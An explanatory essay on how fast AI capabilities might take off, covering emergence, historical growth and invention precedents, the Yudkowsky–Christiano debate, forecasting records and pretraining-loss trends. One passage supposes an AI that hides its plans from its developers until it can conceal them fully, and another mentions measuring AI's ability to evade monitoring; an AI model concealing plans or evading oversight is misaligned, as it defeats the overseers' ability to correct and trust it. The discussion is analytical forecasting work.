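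Later studies have confirmed that scoring can create jumps, but they have also found jumps that it doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test models at different stages of training. It counted right answers and also used two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right answer. By all three measures, performance began to rise sharply only once the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that jumps in some arithmetic and translation tasks remain when the metric changes.

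Some of the remaining jumps come from chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, models of the same size either succeeded or failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. If a company trains only one model of each size, this gradual rise in the chance of success looks like a sudden breakthrough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that sharp jumps during training happen when a model learns which parts of a text to relate to each other for a given task. Its models were small, with at most 410 million parameters.

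An ability that appears at a known level of loss is partly predictable, because loss falls fairly smoothly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 31 models and 12 benchmarks in which a measure closely related to loss had a correlation of about −0.95 with test scores. It also describes work that trains smaller models specifically on a task, so that the ability appears early and researchers can estimate when larger models will acquire it. Such estimates require knowing which ability to look for. AI research depends on many abilities, so a jump in one needn't produce a jump in overall research ability, unless it was the last one missing.

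### Measurements that would still help

Ord most wants to measure the generation time. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it for both the initial training of models on text and the later training on problems with checkable answers. Unlike an estimate of r, the generation time puts a rough limit on near-term progress. If each generation takes three months and at most triples efficiency, efficiency can grow at most 81-fold in a year. If the generation time shrinks to one month, the limit rises to about 530,000-fold. A sharp fall in the generation time would therefore be a warning sign even if capabilities still seemed to be growing normally.

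Repeated estimates of r would show whether returns are improving or getting worse. To make these estimates, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending among human researchers, experiments and AI that does research. It would also help to know whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones, since this largely determines how early anyone could detect an acceleration. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains over a limited number of generations don't imply sustained acceleration, and recommends tracking the gains alongside the time and resources each generation takes.

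No single measure is likely to be reliable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining several, including how researchers spend their time, how companies use their computing power, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. For example, if AI wrote nearly all of a company's code but researchers spent the time they saved checking it, the share of code written by AI would exaggerate how much faster research had become.

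Most of this information exists only inside the companies. Some publish parts of it voluntarily, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the reporting as incomplete and uneven, and suggests that governments consider making it compulsory. The paper also acknowledges that it does not yet have a precise definition of an intelligence explosion, so people with full access to the data could still disagree about whether one had begun.

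## What past growth and inventions suggest about speed

Early measurements of AI progress can't show how fast it will eventually become, so people also argue from history. Those who expect a gradual takeoff cite the spread of industry and the steady improvement of chess programs, while those who expect a sudden one cite the atomic bomb and the first aeroplane.

### More people, more ideas

The longest record is of the size of the human population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains it with two assumptions. One is that each person has the same chance of inventing something that everyone can then use, so technology improves twice as fast when there are twice as many people. The other is that for most of history, populations grew to whatever size their technology could feed. If *p* is the population and *k* is a constant, these assumptions give

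(dp/dt)/p = kp.

So the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Kremer's figures roughly fit this pattern until the 1960s.

| Year | World population (millions) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

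Kremer attributes the later slowdown to rising incomes, since richer people have fewer children.

Kremer also compares five places that lost contact when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size had made no difference, the chance of this exact order would have been 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

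If AI systems can invent things, and the profits pay for more AI systems, the number of inventors could again grow with the economy, even if the human population doesn't. That makes Kremer's model a natural precedent for AI, though it fits less well if thousands of copies of one system produce the same ideas.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits a related model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In this model, growth speeds up by about 46% each time output doubles, and output most likely becomes infinite around 2047. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

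But world economic growth has slowed in recent decades. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the time world output took to double fell from 1,000 years in the first millennium to 15 years in the doubling that ended in 1975, and has since risen to more than 20 years. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity grows by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% over fifty years.

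### How good the ancient data are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for the claim that growth kept accelerating before modern times. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that could have been a one-off change.

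An error in one population estimate is enough to erase the earlier acceleration. In Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.06% a year from then until 1500. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, growth before AD 1 stays at about 0.04% a year, but growth from then until 1500 drops to 0.03%. Kremer argues that even large errors hardly matter over very long periods, because growth must have been tiny. This argument supports the contrast between the Stone Age and today, but not the shape of the curve in between.

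In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thinks continuous acceleration is the better guess. This explanation needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate eras, and he thinks it fits the data since 1500 much better. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, even though any lasting tendency for the growth rate to rise with output leads to a singularity. But he concedes that the data are so bad that sophisticated statistics may be no more useful than informal argument.

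### Growth in steps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes the same history as a series of eras. Within each era, the economy doubles at a steady pace until a faster kind of growth, which started in a small part of the economy, takes over. Hanson adds the growth of animal brains as an era before the human ones.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
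|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If the next speed-up in growth is similar to past ones, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's methods give several dates for the speed-up between 2067 and 2120, but also two in the twentieth century.

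The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson explains this by arguing that the change from farming to industry is still under way, with industrial growth becoming the larger part in 2020. His equations imply a doubling time of about 12 or 13 years at that point, roughly half the actual doubling time, so growth in the current era has so far been slower than in his model.

Another version of the model, with an extra era between farming and industry, fits the data almost as well but gives a less precise forecast, putting the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the twentieth century. The version with the extra era did better, predicting a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold, while the one Hanson prefers predicted only 22-fold.

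Even if Hanson's eras are real, humans have moved from one to another only twice, which is hardly enough to establish a pattern. Like those transitions, AI could remove a limit on the whole economy, in this case the supply of skilled labour. But it isn't obvious why removing a limit on labour should speed up growth about as much as removing a limit on food.

The two accounts of history differ on how much warning people would get. With continuous acceleration, growth rises visibly for decades. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson notes that each change of era took much less time than one doubling in the era before. If a new AI sector doubled every 2.3 weeks and simply added to the existing economy, it would grow from 1% of the size of everything else to 100% in 15 weeks, which would easily count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. Christiano considers an automated sector that doubles every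 year or two, which would take 7 to 13 years to grow by the same amount. Hanson's illustration is somewhere between the two, because he assumes that old and new kinds of growth blend. In it, the change becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### One insight or many

Hanson is usually considered a gradualist, although few people have proposed faster growth than this. In their 2008 debate, he and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, Hanson compared AI to industrialisation, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways without any single decisive moment.

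In the debate, Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team built the first mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools. The tools were excellent, but others adopted the ideas and the team never pulled far ahead. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left the engineers' brains unchanged, while AI would improve the thing that does the thinking.

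Yudkowsky also thinks AI might depend on one key insight, or "secret sauce". The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than one with four times the wingspan of the last one that failed. If intelligence is like this, whoever has the insight could go from an unimpressive system to an overwhelming one with no useful steps in between.

But the aeroplane isn't a very good example of an overwhelming lead. The Wright brothers' first flights covered only hundreds of feet, and it took another 16 years before anyone flew nonstop across the Atlantic. The atomic bomb is a better example, but the Soviet Union tested its own only four years after the United States. An insight that others can steal or rediscover gives its owner a decisive lead only if very fast progress follows.

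So far AI has not developed quite as either man expected. Hanson thought the first human-like AI would be a copy of a human brain running on a computer. Yudkowsky's side argued that transformative AI would not simply be a larger version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Today's leading systems descend from models like GPT-3, with much more computing power and many improvements in training. Several companies have systems of similar ability, which fits Hanson's picture of shared progress better than Yudkowsky's. The missing insight might still turn up. Nobody had discovered nuclear fission by 1935, but it would have been a mistake to rule it out for that reason.

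### Whether a weaker version comes first

Christiano's main argument for a slow takeoff is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still useful enough to change the world. If an AI could make the economy grow by 100% a year, an earlier one could probably have made it grow by 50%. This argument again assumes that developers find simple, valuable improvements early.

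*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search for technologies that improved suddenly. For each of 38 trends, researchers at AI Impacts extrapolated past progress and calculated how many years of expected progress a new invention had delivered at once. They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's worth. These are some of the ten, with sizes from AI Impacts.

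| Event | What improved | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load | 351 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

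Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one jump like this. But the researchers mostly chose trends because someone suspected a jump, so the figure is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It gives a guess that about four of the 50, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, but describes even this as probably too high.

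Large jumps were much more common in particular features of a product than in how well it did its main job. The 16 product features in the survey averaged two large jumps each, while none of the six measures of main performance had any. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after a month. Atomic bombs produced far more energy for their weight than earlier bombs, but it isn't clear that they were cheaper for the same explosive power. This pattern supports Christiano's view, since developers put most of their effort into what customers want.

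Other cases in the survey show how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly that far. When their range finally reached about 1,600 miles, they were already around four times as fast as the best passenger ships. People could have predicted this jump by following the progress of aeroplanes, but not from transatlantic records alone. AI could likewise improve steadily at research while failing at one essential part of it, and then make a large difference as soon as it can do that part too.

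The atomic bomb is the favourite precedent for a sudden takeoff. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first bombs were over two thousand times stronger than the best of them. AI might have a similar threshold, beyond which its improvement sustains itself. But the bomb released a different kind of energy from any earlier explosive, while AI systems below such a threshold are already in wide use. The jump was also sudden for reasons besides physics. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* includes an argument that much of the work was learning to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity. It also includes the objection that people can make any jump look smooth by choosing the right measure and period.

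The steamship *Great Eastern* illustrates that objection. It was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But ship sizes had been following a curve that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes then stopped following the curve, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

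### Yudkowsky's replies

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker version of an invention nearly always comes first, but denies that it has nearly as much effect. No earlier digital currency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, contained little that was new but was far better than earlier Go programs. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its developers would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide all of them might act on them. The AI's behaviour would then have changed suddenly, even though its ability to hide its plans had improved smoothly.

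Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of progress is the same. Christiano answers that he will also predict gradual change in any measure people care about that Yudkowsky names, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does. Yudkowsky expects such measures to change little before the catastrophe, so both views fit the same ordinary-looking data for years.

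They also disagree about what happens near the threshold of self-improvement. Christiano says that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where a reaction that dies out does come before one that keeps growing, but perhaps by only an hour. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons lead to about a million in total before the reaction dies out. If each produces 1.001, the number doubles about every 700 generations.

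Alexander doubts that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction works. Neutrons disappear, but an AI system keeps each improvement while looking for the next. People also already use weak AI to speed up AI research, so the feedback loop has been running for some time with humans in it. If the human work needed for each breakthrough falls gradually from a thousand hours to one, going from one hour to zero won't make much difference. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky has to assume a large gap in which better AI contributes almost nothing more to research, and he sees no particular evidence for one. This is persuasive if human work does shrink smoothly, but the last hour could matter a lot if everything has to wait for the person who supplies it.

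Yudkowsky's best reply applies to all precedents from human history. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. Yudkowsky imagines engineers who think a million times faster. Each doubling would take the same amount of thinking, but they could finish it in 47 seconds. The trend came from human engineers working at human speed, so nobody should expect it to continue unchanged with different engineers. The same applies to Kremer's populations and Hanson's eras, because the ideas in all of them came from people with roughly the same brains.

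Real chip-making would take far longer than 47 seconds, because engineers also need factories and tests. The reply is also weak until AI does most of the research. Until then the old trends should change gradually, and Christiano essentially expects that gradual change to last for years.

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's sudden jump to a lack of money in the field. Few people were trying to build Go programs, so nobody had built any with a strength between the older programs and AlphaGo. He expected far fewer such surprises if AI attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, and said that continued surprises would count against his view. AI has since attracted that much, and the results are mixed. There have been weaker but useful versions of AI at every stage, yet in mathematics AI went from losing to specialists in June 2026 to solving a Millennium problem in September.

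### Crossing the human range

Chess programs improved gradually through the range of human ability. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played in tournaments at roughly the level of an average club player, and it took another 30 years for a computer to beat the world champion. Progress was so smooth that Grace calls a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 "eye-catching". A fast takeoff is easier to imagine if, unlike in chess, all humans have nearly the same ability, because AI would then look stupid for a long time and match people only briefly before surpassing them.

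Go programs also spent decades below the level of good amateurs, but then overtook the best human players more quickly. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone needed a four-stone head start to beat a retired champion. Three years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, without a head start. In 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and, after three days of playing against itself, was better than the version that had beaten Lee.

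The three days cover only one training run, and the research took longer, but the figure is still relevant to takeoff. If a company trains a system from below human level to far above it in a single run, the weaker versions that Christiano expects will exist only as saved copies that nobody has used. This is less likely when companies release new models every few months, at least while each model is only moderately better than the last.

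In mathematics, AI crossed most of the range of human ability in about five years. In 2021, language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong. Yudkowsky and Christiano chose to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, and Yudkowsky gave AI slightly better odds than Christiano did of winning a gold medal by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 and solved famous open problems in 2026. In forecasting, AI almost caught up with Metaculus's professionals in about a year, but it has not clearly surpassed them.

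These times seem to be getting shorter, though the comparison is rough because the tasks start at different points and recent systems used far more money and computing power. These tasks also have clear scores, and nobody has a comparable record for running a company or winning a war, which AI would need to be good at to take over. On the tasks with such records, the human range has been wide enough that people usually had years to notice AI's progress.

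### Choosing the precedent

Astral Codex Ten calls the exchange of such examples "reference class tennis". One player argues that AI takeoff will be slow because AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, or an invention like the computer. The other argues that it will be fast because AI is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans, or an invention like the atomic bomb. The players end up with absurd comparisons, arguing that takeoff will be slow because AI comes in a hard case like a turtle, or fast because AI is dangerous like a tiger.

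All of these descriptions are partly true, so choosing one settles the answer before anyone looks at AI itself. Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that the available analogies contradict each other and that people should study how self-improvement would work, though he has continued to use analogies. A precedent is more useful when its cause is known and researchers can look for the same cause in AI. The transatlantic flight record jumped because aeroplanes had been getting faster while their limited range held them back, and researchers can check whether AI also has several strengths held back by one remaining weakness.

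The same precedents can give very different estimates of the chance of a sudden jump in AI progress, depending on whether jumps are measured per year or as a share of progress. In AI Impacts' survey, the average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump each year. At that rate, the chance of one in the next decade of AI would be about 1%. But such jumps also accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the survey. If AI makes as much progress in ten years as other technologies made in centuries, the yearly rate will badly understate the chance of a jump.

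## How well AI progress has been forecast

Historical precedents point to different speeds of AI improvement, but people have also made dated forecasts about AI itself, and some of those dates have passed. These forecasts cover how well AI will score on tests in the next year or two, when AI will be able to do AI research without people, and how fast it will improve after that. So far, most of the results that can be checked are for forecasts of test scores and a few forecasts of revenue and jobs.

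### Test scores, revenue and jobs

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took between six and eighteen months.

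| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
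| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about AI progress on FrontierMath, but still expected scores to take until 2030 to get near the top of the scale. Todd gives two reasons for such underestimates. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, fast progress is easy to miss when scores are low. A score that doubles every six months takes six months to rise from 2% to only 4%, but reaches 32% a year and a half later.

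Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Todd gave such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that AI would find new insights much harder than difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it.

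These misses are not independent evidence, because one unexpected speed-up in AI makes every forecast too slow at once. For other periods, forecasts were too fast. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, with AI perhaps managing eight-hour programming tasks with a 50% success rate by the summer. Progress on that measure was only about 50% faster than its historical rate.

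Famous predictions have also done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent and had graded five by August. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. AI didn't make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and in 2025 it didn't write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, or become smarter than any human.

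Three of those four misses were about AI's role at work, while the success was about an exam result. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technical progress is easier to predict than AI's effects on society. Todd's results seem to suggest the opposite, since most forecasters were right that AI would not have much effect on GDP or employment by now, but wrong about the test scores. However, a forecast of little change is easy to get right for a while, and getting it right doesn't show that anyone can predict when large effects will start.

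Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting the direction of AI test scores but poor at predicting the size of the change. Anyone who extended the fast trend that began in 2024 would have beaten most experts, but that was a bold forecast to make in early 2025.

### When a trend changes

The broadest measure of that trend is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Single tests are a poor basis for long-run trends, because new tests are too hard for old models and old tests are too easy for new ones. Epoch AI therefore gives each AI model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and chooses the numbers that best fit all the published scores using

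score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. But the size of a point depends on this formula, so a ten-point gain at the top of the scale isn't necessarily the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain lower down.

By late 2025, Epoch AI had found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that, with the change in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Epoch AI also compared several kinds of curve on three measures that had sped up, and the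 best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Nobody could have predicted the line for reasoning models from the earlier line alone.

The industry's overall trend can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's change came from switching to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI did, rather than from AI speeding up its own development.

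In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the index had recently been rising by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, 20 points more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored a year earlier. So the index has recently risen faster than its trend, but not dramatically.

### What loss measures

Another measure has changed far more abruptly. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and only afterwards teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its loss over *N* tokens is

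*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^*L*, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI just harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor, so progress in prediction is what to track. The figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics (summarised in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

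*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models that OpenAI tested on part of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

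Standard scaling laws don't predict anything like this. Under these laws, loss falls towards a minimum as computing power grows, and each doubling reduces it by less than the last. A steady increase in computing power should therefore produce a curve that flattens.

### Why the curve broke

The old trend may never have been a good guide to what OpenAI could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training done after pretraining. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

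gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this is most of the explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept adding chips. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research paid off at once. The company's president described the model it finished around March in much the same way. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

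Part of the break could also come from how loss was measured. Ord suspects this, Mowshowitz doubts it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which may have distorted the trend. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, so loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for that, the early trend looks flatter than it was. But the token change can't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026, long after it was made.

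The more worrying possibility is that AI is already speeding up research on pretraining. If the cause is a backlog, loss would go back to falling slowly once it runs out, whereas research that AI speeds up could keep getting faster. Nine months of data after the break aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, particularly since both could be true.

Test scores also haven't improved to match the fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis about why neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows the same break. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but most tests let the model write at length before it answers, and models differ in how much they gain from that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving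 rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict its abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Loss as a basis for limits

Besides using loss for forecasting, Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not to pass each limit until they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring their systems.

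Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit:

- It leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.
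- Companies could shift the number by changing how they train a model or how they format the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make AI stronger.

Kaplan supports the first objection with figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
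|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index, about a year and a half of progress at its recent pace. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The gaps are smaller among three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which have nearly equal loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not how low they are.

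According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. They might move very fast once the limit rose.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap on loss would slow AI progress. Open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into what it doesn't cover.

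Halving the speed would still help anyone who needs time to prepare a lot. Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, though Pachocki doesn't propose doing that either. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, of how well AI can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to takeoff, and people disagree about it the most.

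### When AI will do the research

No AI system can yet replace a company's whole research staff, so nobody can score forecasts of when one will, but it is possible to check how much those forecasts have changed. The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed series, starting with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In that scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

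The title of AI 2027 misled many people about its forecast. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Suppose the chance is 20% for 2027, 15% for each of the next two years, and the other 50% is spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total chance reaches 50%.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) calculated that AI had moved at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace on the quantities they could measure. They later raised this to about 75%. Todd, citing a newer estimate of 70–90%, counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. But the scenario underestimated earnings. It had the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

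| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI does all coding | most likely in 2027, median later |
| December 2025 | AI does all coding | 3 to 5 years later than the previous model's median |
| April 2026 | AI does all coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI does all AI research | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI does all AI research | all the forecasters think 2027 likely |

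### How the forecasting model works

The December 2025 forecast came from a new model that divides the future into three stages (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

1. AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizon to the task length that full automation would seem to require, then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for help from AI itself, and for the possibility that long tasks get easier to master.
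2. AI acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. People then have nothing left to add.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find, and otherwise it fizzles out until more computing power arrives.

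Only some of the numbers in the model come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the guesses is the time horizon needed for full automation, which strongly affects the forecast. Suppose AI can do four-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months. Full automation would then arrive in just under two years if it requires AI to do tasks that take a working month, or in three years if it requires tasks that take a working year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear which length is right, or whether any finite length would be enough.

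In August they therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain in speed doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, programmers would be three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two.

### What moved the dates

In December 2025, the forecasters moved their dates later, more because they had changed their model than because of new evidence about AI. They decided they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before automating it fully. Kokotajlo felt the new dates were too late, given how fast coding agents had improved over the previous year, but he mostly deferred to the model.

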